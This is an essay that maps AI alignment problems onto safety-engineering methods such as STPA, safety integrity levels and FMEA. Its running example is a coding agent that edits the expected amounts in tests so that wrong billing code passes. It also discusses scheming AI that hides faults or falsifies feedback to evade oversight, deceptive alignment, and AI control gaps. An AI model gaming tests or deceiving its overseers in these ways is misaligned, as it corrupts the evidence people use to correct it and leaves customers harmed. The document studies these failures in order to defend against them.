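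Scalable oversight is the effort to keep supervision effective as AI systems take on work that people find hard to check. In system safety terms, it concerns the feedback a controller needs to keep its process model, its beliefs about what it controls, accurate. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. The controller may overestimate an AI system and rely on it for work beyond its abilities. Conditions may change and bring out new behaviour that monitoring misses. An AI system may try to avoid oversight by manipulating the information it sends back.

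Those cases all involve missing, outdated or false information. Scalable oversight also covers feedback that is complete and true but too hard for the controller to judge. A reviewer could have an accurate log of everything an agent did in a month and still not know whether the software it designed was sound. The reviewer needs help interpreting the log, and that help may come from another AI system that also needs checking.

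### Testing a part without knowing its use

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets engineers analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", independently of any particular use. McDermid and colleagues consider this similar in concept to model evaluations, which test a general-purpose model's abilities and behaviour before anyone knows what people will build with it.

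They report that the method is difficult even for cars. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that different vehicles could use in different ways. A car might have one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or only rear motors, either one on the axle or one for each wheel. Analysing all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one real design.

A language model can be used in far more configurations than a motor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' workflows strongly shape how a model behaves, and that people discover new capabilities after release. A motor supplier can write down assumptions about load and temperature for the car maker to check. Evaluation results would be more useful to people building on a model if the results came with similar assumptions, such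 as which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and which safeguards were on.

*AI Safety* (2026) suggests organising this work so that a system assessed at one stage can become a component in the next. Engineers can start with a bare model, or with an agent that already has its own tools and guardrails, and assess it together with its surrounding safeguards. For example, a hospital could assess a model with its filters, and then assess the triage service that contains both.

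Researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI also use "trustworthiness" in a special sense. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that a model could cause a catastrophe but claim that it won't because it robustly behaves as intended. McDermid and colleagues see an "obvious analogy" with the safety of the intended function (SOTIF), a branch of safety engineering that is most explicit in the car industry. SOTIF covers whether a system is safe when it works as intended. Engineers had previously tended to assume that it was.

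The analogy is helpful because SOTIF and trustworthiness arguments both address harm that can occur when no part is broken, in surroundings that nobody fully knows. But in a trustworthiness argument, developers try to show that the model behaves as intended and then conclude that it is safe. Engineers using SOTIF start from the intended behaviour and check whether it is safe, a step Khlaaf accuses AI developers of skipping. A developer would need to show both that the model behaves as intended and that the intended behaviour is safe.

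### Threat models and dangerous capabilities

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how a particular harm could happen, including who would cause it and how they would use the AI model. STPA's "loss scenario" seems a closer match than "hazardous event", the equivalent that Feakins and colleagues suggest, because a loss scenario describes the causes that lead to a hazard and then to a loss. A hazardous event is only one moment in that account, such as when an AI model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon.

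Security engineers used the term "threat model" before AI researchers did, and with a different meaning. Khlaaf explains that threat modelling in security protects a system from a hostile environment, whereas safety analysis protects the environment from the system. When AI researchers write a threat model of what an AI model might do to the public, they are doing what engineers call safety analysis.

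AI developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at which a model needs extra safeguards. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework had thresholds for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to speed up AI research. McDermid and colleagues consider these neither hazards nor failure modes, but "perhaps best thought of as particular risks". But Feakins and colleagues treat the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a hazardous event. Habli is an author of both papers, so the translation is not settled even among close colleagues.

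In aviation, a "particular risk" is a failure whose consequences spread far beyond the part that failed. The standard example is a jet engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time. Dangerous capabilities could similarly spread harm across boundaries. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every kind of transport were hit together, a scenario that no regulator of a single industry can consider.

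They also argue that a capability's risk, like a model's, depends on its application. A model that could acquire resources to run more copies of itself might use them to search for signs of cancer or to draw cats. Like "hazardous event" for deceptive alignment, "particular risk" is an imperfect translation because it refers to an event, whereas a capability is a lasting property of a model.

### Capability thresholds and safety integrity levels

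Feakins and colleagues also compare developers' capability levels with safety integrity levels (SILs), the dependability scale from the previous section. SILs come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and apply to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the measure depends on how often people need the function. If they need it no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability of failure each time. If they need it more often or continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

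| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of failure each time | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

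The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from an industry group, shows how such a number is calculated. Its example is a function with three pressure sensors, two of which must agree; duplicate electronics; and two shut-off valves, either of which is enough. Using failure rates for each part, the workshop calculates that the function would fail about once in 777 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. With more cautious assumptions about shared causes of failure and about faults that the yearly test misses, the result is once in 295, which is still SIL 2. In both calculations the valves contribute about four-fifths of the failure probability, so an engineer who wanted to reach SIL 3 would start with them.

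Capability thresholds include no such number. One Google DeepMind threshold described a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, but not how often the safeguards around it may fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The paper argues that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors that affect the risk.

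The thresholds are more like an earlier step in the engineers' process, when they judge how much protection a system needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a scale of how critical a system is. Car and aircraft standards define how much rigour each level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

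Adding a number would be harder than it looks. Suppose a developer requires a filter to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with making a weapon. That is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the table's first column of figures. But if 100 such requests arrive every hour, the hourly column applies. The filter would miss one request every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 if every miss counts as a dangerous failure. People who want the answer will also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and real attackers can improve their odds by learning from their failures.

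Integrity levels also have weaknesses. Calculations like the one for the valves cover random hardware failures, and Lohn quotes warnings in aviation and US military standards that software failure rates cannot be calculated the same way. For software, a higher level mostly means stricter development and testing methods. Khlaaf argues that many of these methods, such as formal verification, do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for functions at SIL 2 or above.

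According to Lohn's figures, AI was far from meeting these standards in 2020. The best image classifiers misclassified more than 1 in 100 images. A system that processed ten images a second would have needed 99.999997% accuracy to reach even the lowest aviation level. However, a system can be more reliable than its parts. Under the car standard, two sufficiently independent parts at the second-lowest of four levels can together meet the highest level, so a fallible model might be acceptable if it is combined with independent safeguards.

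### Scheming and the insider threat

Safety engineering has no close equivalent for scheming. An engineer can describe some of its effects, such as false feedback or an ignored command. Barrett and colleagues even consider an AI system that manipulates an authentication check so that its legitimate controller appears to be an impostor. But mechanical parts such as valves do not hide their faults during an inspection to avoid replacement, and the term "false feedback" covers both a broken sensor and a deliberate lie.

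The nearest term to scheming is "insider threat", which in security means a person with legitimate access who may misuse it. Organisations respond by limiting each person's access, keeping logs and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. These measures suit AI agents well, but under Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security, scheming does not fit neatly into either field. A scheming system is an adversary, which is normally a matter for security, but it is also the system that safety engineers are trying to protect everyone else from.

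An AI system also differs from a human insider in ways that affect which safeguards to choose. Lohn points out that because human operators differ, there is some protection against all of them failing in the same way, but testing every one in depth is impractical. Developers can test one AI model very thoroughly, but if it is scheming, every copy may be scheming too. A rule that two people must approve a payment gives much less protection if both are replaced by copies of the same model.

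### Words with two meanings

Some words need translating even though both fields already use them.

| Word | Common meaning in AI alignment | Common meaning in safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The ability to direct, modify or shut down an AI system | Keeping a system within its safety constraints |
| Failure mode | A general kind of problem, such as reward hacking | A specific way in which a part or function fails |
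| Robustness | Behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack | Withstanding faults and difficult conditions; deliberate attacks are mainly a security matter |
| Assurance | Finding out whether a system performs as expected | Justified confidence that a system does its job without unacceptable risk |

"Control" probably causes the most confusion. The International AI Safety Report, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In STAMP, any violation of a system's safety constraints is a loss of control, so the wrong bills would qualify even though the company could switch the billing agent off at any time. Safety engineers also use "controls" to mean safeguards, so a report of "inadequate controls" may refer to something as ordinary as a missing code review.

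Definitions of "assurance" differ in what has to be established. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which applies US defence principles, defines it as a state in which the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A system could perform exactly as expected and still not meet the second definition if the expected risk was too high.

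"Red teaming" has also changed meaning. Khlaaf explains that in cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A company that reports extensive red teaming may therefore have learned a lot about its model without learning whether its staff would notice an attack.

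Even the word "risk" can mislead readers who move between the two fields. Safety engineers usually assess a system's total risk, before and after safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that many frontier AI developers instead assess marginal risk, which is the difference from a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each release were 10% riskier than the last, a developer who compared only consecutive releases would see a small increase each time, but after ten releases the total risk would be about 2.6 times the original.

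### Earlier attempts at a shared vocabulary

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) divided AI safety problems into specification problems and robustness problems, which is roughly the engineer's distinction between a wrong requirement and a system that fails to meet a correct one. They built small simulated worlds for testing AI agents, each with a reward that the agent could observe and a hidden performance score that measured what the designers wanted. If the reward and the score differed, the agent faced a specification problem, such as reward gaming. If they matched and the difficulty lay elsewhere, for example in changed conditions or an adversary, the agent faced a robustness problem.

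In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced their division into specification, robustness and assurance to alignment researchers, and it is still a useful first step in translation. Outer alignment and specification gaming belong under specification, distributional shift under robustness, and oversight under assurance. Scheming is harder to place because it involves a wrong goal and also undermines the checks meant to find it.

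*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) borrowed a formula from risk analysis in which risk equals vulnerability times exposure times hazard. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazards inherent in the model. Under this formula, alignment is only one way to reduce risk. But the formula treats a model's bad goals as hazards, which fits the ISO/IEC definition of a hazard but conflicts with the stricter one in the STPA handbook.

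The Singapore Consensus makes part of the translation easier by narrowing the meaning of alignment. It notes that scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have. Much current research therefore uses a working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Engineers could treat this as conformity with requirements, for which they have many methods. But two billing agents that behaved identically in every test would then count as equally aligned, even if one wanted correct bills and the other was waiting for a chance to edit the tests.

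## Restating an alignment problem as a hazard analysis

Deciding what to do about a coding agent that edits its own tests takes more than a list of equivalent terms. A safety engineer would carry out a hazard analysis. STPA is a reasonable method to try because it handles people, organisations and software in the same way as hardware, and several research groups have already applied it to AI. It is based on STAMP, Leveson's account of how accidents happen, so STAMP's three main ideas come first.

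### Constraints, control structures and process models

One safety constraint in aviation is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. No airline can guarantee this by itself. Leveson and Thomas point out that if every airline chose its own times and routes, they might all try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock. Air traffic control exists because somebody has to keep the aircraft apart.

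A control structure consists of the people, organisations and machines that direct one another, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. Engineers draw it as a hierarchy, with commands going down and feedback going up. Air traffic controllers are above pilots because they issue instructions pilots generally have to follow. A pilot who declares an emergency makes the controllers respond, but the declaration is still feedback, because the pilot isn't managing the airspace. A downward arrow means only that someone can send a command. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so it can include an AI agent that ignores its instructions.

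Process models, or controllers' beliefs about what they control, can be wrong. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would work as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines instead pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. High power would have been the right command if the reversers had deployed, just as approving the release would have been the right decision if the billing program had been what the manager thought it was.

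A controller also needs a way to choose actions, which engineers call a control algorithm. A pilot's comes from training and procedures, and a coding agent's comes from its training and prompt. A controller can choose badly despite having accurate beliefs, or choose sensibly based on false ones, and the two problems need different fixes.

### Step one: losses, hazards and a boundary

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) summarises the four steps of STPA as identifying the losses to prevent, modelling the system, identifying the behaviour to prevent, and determining how that behaviour could occur.

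Analysts identify the losses by asking who has a stake in the system and what they value. The billing company's customers want to pay what they owe, and the company wants to keep its customers. The two losses are therefore that customers pay wrong amounts and that the company loses customers. A loss should not name a component or a cause, so "the agent cheats" is not on the list.

The analyst then draws a boundary around whatever the system's designers can at least partly control. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. The billing company controls its release process, its staff and the agent's permissions. It can choose a different agent, but it can't control how the developer trained this one, so the agent's training falls outside the boundary, as the wind does for the plant.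 An AI developer analysing the same agent would put training inside the boundary.

Two hazards follow:

- The company releases billing software that computes wrong amounts.
- The company cannot tell which customers it has billed wrongly.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. Here, the company must not release software that computes wrong amounts, and it must be able to tell which customers it has billed wrongly. Analysts can also add constraints for when prevention fails, such as requiring the company to detect and correct wrong bills before customers pay.

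These constraints sound obvious, and they are meant to be general. A specific measure such as "lock the test files" would be premature, because locking the files doesn't help if the tests never covered rounding.

### Step two: the control structure

The codebase, which contains the billing program and its tests, is at the bottom of the billing company's control structure, below four controllers.

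| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Approve, delay or withdraw a release | Test results, the reviewer's approval |
| Reviewer | Accept or reject a change to the code | The change, the agent's summary, test results |
| Developer | Set the agent's task and permissions, or stop it | The agent's summary, test results |
| Agent | Edit the program, edit the tests | Test results |

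All four controllers depend on test results, and the agent can edit the tests. In control terms, the tests are a sensor that the controllers above the agent rely on, and the agent can adjust it. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing a control structure can make such flaws "painfully obvious". The company could have found this flaw before it used an AI agent, because the flaw exists whenever one person can edit both the program and the tests.

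The agent is a controller because it decides what to change in the code, but it is also controlled by the developer. Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems often have this dual role. Customers do not appear in the table, although their complaints, which arrive after the loss, are the only direct feedback on the bills themselves.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, because designers would have left out any command that was always unsafe. Analysts therefore look for contexts in which a hazard results when a controller does not give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it going for too long or too short a time. Each cell below describes one such context.

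| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits an expected amount | The billing rule has changed, so the old amount is wrong | The existing amount is correct | Nobody has settled the correct amount yet | Does not apply |
| Developer lets the agent edit tests | The tests are out of date and nobody else can correct them | The task is only to repair the program | Nobody has saved a copy of the correct tests yet | The permission outlasts the task that needed it |
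| Reviewer rejects a change | The change replaces a correct amount with a wrong one | The change repairs an error that is already affecting customers | The release has already gone out | Does not apply |
| Manager approves a release | The release would correct bills that are now wrong | The program rounds amounts wrongly | The reviewer has not finished | Does not apply |

The "not given" column is easy to neglect, but it shows a problem with the obvious fix of barring the agent from editing tests. If the company changes its rounding rule, the old expected amounts become wrong, and someone has to be able to correct them. Otherwise, the agent could change a correct program to match the outdated tests, and customers would get wrong bills from software that passes every test.

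The table also shows a mistake in step one. A manager who fails to approve a repair leaves defective software in use but does not release any. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to revise the hazards when they find such a mistake. A better wording for the first hazard is "the company bills customers with software that computes wrong amounts".

Each context has to describe the actual conditions, not what somebody believes about them. "The manager approves a release while the program rounds amounts wrongly" is correct. Adding "because the manager trusts the tests" would be a mistake at this stage, because it would settle on one cause before anyone had looked for others. Analysts also list an unsafe command even when a safeguard against it exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail.

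Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. Completeness means every unsafe command has a place in the table, but an analyst may still fail to think of some of them.

### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe command could arise, or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses a newer version of this step, in which analysts look for four situations. The controller may act unsafely despite accurate feedback, or may act on bad feedback. A safe command may fail to reach what it is meant to control, or may reach it but not have the expected effect.

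Suppose the reviewer accepts the agent's change because they believe that passing tests mean working code. The scenario is incomplete until it explains why the reviewer believes this. Perhaps, before the company used agents, the people who wrote the tests were rarely under pressure to make them pass, so a pass was good evidence. The company then let the agent edit the tests, and nobody told the reviewer that a pass now meant less. The feedback is accurate, since the tests do pass, but it is no longer good evidence that the code works. Telling the reviewer to "check the test results carefully" would not have prevented this, because they would have seen the tests pass and accepted the change.

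A more careful reviewer might look at the edits to the tests, but only after reading the agent's explanation, which might say that the expected amounts were out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and three co-authors, describes how such an explanation can anchor even a careful reviewer, who then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. If Carlucci and colleagues are right, giving reviewers more time would not solve this.

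The agent needs its own scenarios. Alignment researchers have three rival explanations for its edit, and each can serve as one. If the agent wrongly took the expected amounts to be out of date, its process model was at fault. If it had learned to make failures disappear by any means, or was pursuing a passing score for its own sake, its control algorithm was at fault. An STPA analyst writes down all three scenarios, without having to choose between them, and looks for constraints that would prevent the loss in each case.

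Safe commands can also fail. The reviewer might reject the change after an automated process has already built a release from it. The developer might revoke the agent's permission to edit tests while an older login still works. The manager might withdraw the release after the bills have been mailed.

### The constraints that follow

Inverting the unsafe commands and blocking the scenarios gives the company a set of specific constraints:

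- The agent must not be able to change the evidence by which people judge its work.
- Someone other than the agent must be able to correct a wrong test, and must record where the correct amount came from.
- The reviewer must see changes to tests separately from changes to the program, and before reading the agent's explanation.
- The manager must not approve a release without at least one result that the agent could not influence.
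- A change in permissions must take effect everywhere at once.
- The company must be able to withdraw a release and identify every customer it billed with it.

Each constraint traces back through a scenario and an unsafe command to a hazard and a loss, so an engineer who later wants to drop a constraint can see what it was for.

A diagnosis of "specification gaming" would probably have led to the first constraint and perhaps the fourth. Because it concerns the agent and its objective, it would not have led to the outdated tests, the anchored reviewer, the old login or the bills in the post. A company that fixed only the agent's objective would still have those problems the next time a hurried contractor edited a test.

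But the diagnosis gives reason to think the agent may keep looking for gaps, which the analysis does not. If the company locks the test files, an agent trained to pass tests may write a program that handles the tested amounts and little else, much as Claude Code often did in the experiments by Gabor and colleagues. An analyst can add this to the loss scenarios, and Carlucci and colleagues do list one in which a blocked agent finds another route. However, the four questions don't show that this scenario is much more likely than a wiring fault.

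Calling the behavior "specification gaming" also suggests that the agent will do the same at other companies and on other tasks. The fix is better training, which the billing company cannot recommend because training is outside the boundary of its analysis.

### Changing the steps to fit AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three real AI systems to find out how well its steps carry over. One was a linear regression model for warning doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to set insulin doses without a human in the loop. The third was text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards.

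The researchers had uneven access to these projects. For the sepsis model, they relied on one meeting and a published paper. For the insulin system, they met monthly with two researchers for eight months, and for the image software, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Rismani did all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

They found that the four steps worked but needed some adaptation, most of all the first. Listing losses such as death and injury was not enough, so they added losses of privacy, creativity and diversity. They also drew the boundaries around data collection, development and use, where people make decisions, instead of around the model. Developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns.

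Control structures needed more flexibility too. The sepsis model only advises doctors, but if a hospital required them to act on its alerts, the model would in effect control them, and the same software would have a different place in the hierarchy.

The sepsis case also shows why the analysis has to include the doctor. The model could pass an accuracy audit, and a baby could still die because a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much.

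Rismani and colleagues describe one type of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. This seems to overstate the novelty, since Leveson and Thomas already tell analysts to consider control algorithms that become inadequate as things change. The main difference is speed, because a supplier can replace the model overnight.

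None of the three systems was an agent. *RL-STPA* (2026) likewise concludes that analysts have to reinterpret the steps for trained neural networks, whereas in traditional systems each step maps clearly onto engineered components.

### Misalignment as a mistaken belief

Barrett and colleagues analysed a simple control loop, with people supervising a system that contains an AI, rather than one specific system. They went through the loop's parts, asking how characteristics of AI could cause each to fail, and arranged the answers in two tables. One runs from effects to causes, for engineers who have a particular system to protect, and the other from causes to effects, for people who make rules about AI.

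The analysis treats much of misalignment as a flaw in the human controller's process model. In outer misalignment, the controller wrongly believes that developers trained the AI on the right objective. In inner misalignment, the controller wrongly believes that the AI learned that objective. In deceptive alignment, the controller wrongly believes that the AI's good behaviour in tests verified its aims.

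In the billing company case, this suggests asking what the developer believed about the agent. A developer who knew that the agent optimized only for passing tests would probably not have let it edit the tests. People can sometimes use a misaligned system safely if they understand how it is misaligned, just as they can work with a saw that they know pulls to the left.

This treatment is limited, because correcting the developer's belief does not change the agent's goals. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and write that they "do not attempt to address loss of control concerns such as alignment". Their tables list misalignment among the causes of loss of control, but they leave solving it to others. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than people.

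The tables include many causes that have little to do with the AI's goals. People may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because their organisation depends on it. They may relax safeguards after a quiet period, mistaking luck for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. The system may also act faster than its supervisors can respond.

Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply, and many rows of the table were relevant. But they chose the case themselves and did not compare their framework with any other method.

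### Gaps in AI developers' published plans

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that works inside a frontier AI company and can change the company's code. They modelled a generic company from public documents and applied three methods to it. The situation is much like the billing case, but the stakes are higher.

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems still mainly at the concept stage. Engineers check a description of how the system is supposed to operate to see whether every control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a description, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Where these sources did not address a question of governance, the researchers recorded a gap rather than guessing.

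They found about 50 gaps. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring, restricted environments and code review, but much less so about who sets the policies behind them. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
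- reporting incidents

The documents also named someone who could temporarily expand a model's internal use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it.

These findings are about documents, and Carlucci and colleagues say that the companies may well have people in these roles whom they haven't named publicly. If so, a company could close several gaps by publishing a job title. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a controller is missing or undisclosed. Some of the gaps concern duties that California law already imposes.

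The researchers then applied STPA. In one of the unsafe control actions they identified, the safety team stops an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen even if every person and program does its job, because the approval procedure is slow or an alert is delayed. Delay seems to be a real concern, since OpenAI reported a review delay of about 30 minutes in its monitoring of internal coding agents, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

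They use their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for problems that build up through ordinary variations in work. One result is that as agents write more of a company's code, they also write more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge later code, so any bias the agents share gradually becomes part of the standard. The billing company could forbid agents to edit tests for their own tasks and still find, a year later, that agents had written most of its tests.

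### How the analysis can go wrong

Where analysts draw the boundary largely determines what they can find. If the billing company's analyst had included only the agent and the codebase, the analysis would have left out the manager and the reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the AI company and defined losses from its point of view. Their six losses include intellectual property, reputation and revenue, but not deaths or injuries among the public. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse to act on. That is reasonable for a method paper, but a regulator would need a different list of losses.

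A boundary can also be too vague. For the text-to-image software, Rismani and colleagues rejected "use of the demo" because nobody could say which hazards were controllable within it. They chose making and sharing a particular storyboard instead.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. Analysts also apply the basic terms differently. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STPA to public-sector algorithms, treats the opacity of a decision-making algorithm as a system hazard. Under the handbook's rules, opacity looks more like a cause, since it describes one component. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. This would reveal omissions,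 but it multiplies the work.

The amount of work STPA requires is already a problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls the method labour-intensive and identifies cost as the main obstacle to its use, which is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim that it costs much less than older methods. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the full method was too complex for the participants, so they only helped map the system and the researchers did the rest.

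One response is to give some of the work to AI. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate loss scenarios and a separate instance to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios get considered. It also comes close to a hazard on their list, in which the system under evaluation influences the criteria for evaluating it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines this concern by applying STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool, with the language model, the automated checks and the engineer on call as its controllers.

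A good analysis can produce more loss scenarios than anyone can use. Carlucci and colleagues began with seven control actions and derived 22 unsafe ones, and from those about 250 loss scenarios. They grouped these into 35 general types but did not rank them, because nobody outside the companies has data on how often they occur.

Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but here that would leave the list almost unsorted, because the hazards mostly lead to the same losses. Seven of the eight can lead to the loss of human control over the company's systems, and all eight can damage its reputation.

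The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence that these analyses prevent harm from AI. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice, Barrett and colleagues used an imaginary case, and Rismani and colleagues did not report whether their analyses made the three systems safer. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier study by Simon Mylius as showing that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. That is encouraging, but identifying more causes does not necessarily reduce accidents.

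Blind tests could provide better evidence. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons, analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Researchers could run the same test for AI by giving analysts the design of a system that later went wrong. A list of 250 scenarios would probably include the real cause, so the researchers would also have to count the false leads.

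## Using failure-mode analysis and its arithmetic

STPA is newer than three other methods for analyzing how systems fail: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). An engineer could apply any of them to the billing company's coding agent. FMEA and fault trees also include arithmetic, which appeals to people who want to quantify the risk from an AI system. The calculations are easy, but the results can be wrong by a factor of twenty or more.

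### Three older methods

FMEA works from the parts of a system upwards. An engineer lists what each part should do, how it could fail to do it, what would follow, what might cause the failure, and what the company already does to catch it. For the coding agent, the worksheet might begin like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect on the agent's task | Effect on the company | Possible cause | Existing control |
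|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | Overwrites an expected amount in a test | The test passes | Customers get wrong bills | Training that rewarded passing tests | The reviewer reads the change |
| Repair the program | Writes code that handles only the tested amounts | Every visible test passes | Customers with other amounts get wrong bills | Training that rewarded passing tests | None |
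| Run the tests | Tests an old copy of the program | The results describe the wrong program | The company releases an untested program | A leftover file | None |
| Report the work | Leaves an edit out of its summary | The reviewer looks in the wrong place | A wrong test stays in use | A task too long for the agent to keep track of | An automatic list of changed files |

Filling in such a worksheet is dull, but it quickly shows that nothing protects the company against two of the four failures.

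Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a hazard down to its causes. The hazard might be that the company bills customers with software that computes wrong amounts. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. In this example, an AND gate joins three events: the program is wrong, the tests pass anyway, and the reviewer accepts the change. Each event has its own causes. The tests could pass because the agent altered an expected amount, or because no test covers the faulty rule. The reviewer could accept the change after misreading the code, or because the tests passed.

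In principle, a wrong program has to get past both the tests and the reviewer. But if the reviewer trusts the tests, an agent that alters them can defeat both checks with one edit. McDermid and colleagues describe the usual design rule that no single point of failure should be able to cause a hazard. The company could meet this rule by having the reviewer calculate a few bills by hand.

A HAZOP team prompts its questions about a flow with guidewords, of which McDermid and colleagues give four. If the flow is the agent's changes to the code, the guidewords suggest cases like these:

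- **Omission:** the agent notices a second rounding error and neither repairs nor reports it.
- **Commission:** the agent edits a test file that nobody asked it to change.
- **Too much:** the agent rewrites forty files to fix one line, and the reviewer cannot check them all.
- **Other than:** the agent changes the expected amount when it should have changed the rounding rule.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues rejected all three methods for their coding agent inside an AI company. Fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. HAZOP assumes process steps with a clear intent and no adversary. FMEA examines parts one at a time, so it is less suited to risks that come from their interactions. These reasons are good for that case but weaker for the billing company, where the hazard begins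 with a particular release and everyone agrees on what the program should do.

### The risk priority number

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, and engineers often use a risk priority number (RPN) to decide which to deal with first. To calculate the RPN, the analyst scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three scores.

Newcomers can easily misread the detection scale. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, explain that a high score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, which introduced FMEA to people who work on machine learning, describe the scale the other way round. Anyone who followed their wording literally would prioritize the failures that are easiest to catch.

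Suppose the billing company's analyst gives the altered test a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 5. The RPN is 8 × 3 × 5, or 120. In another failure mode, the agent writes slow code and the bills go out a day late. The analyst scores this 4, 6 and 5, so the RPN is again 120. The two failures rank equally, although one takes money from customers and the other delays their bills by a day.

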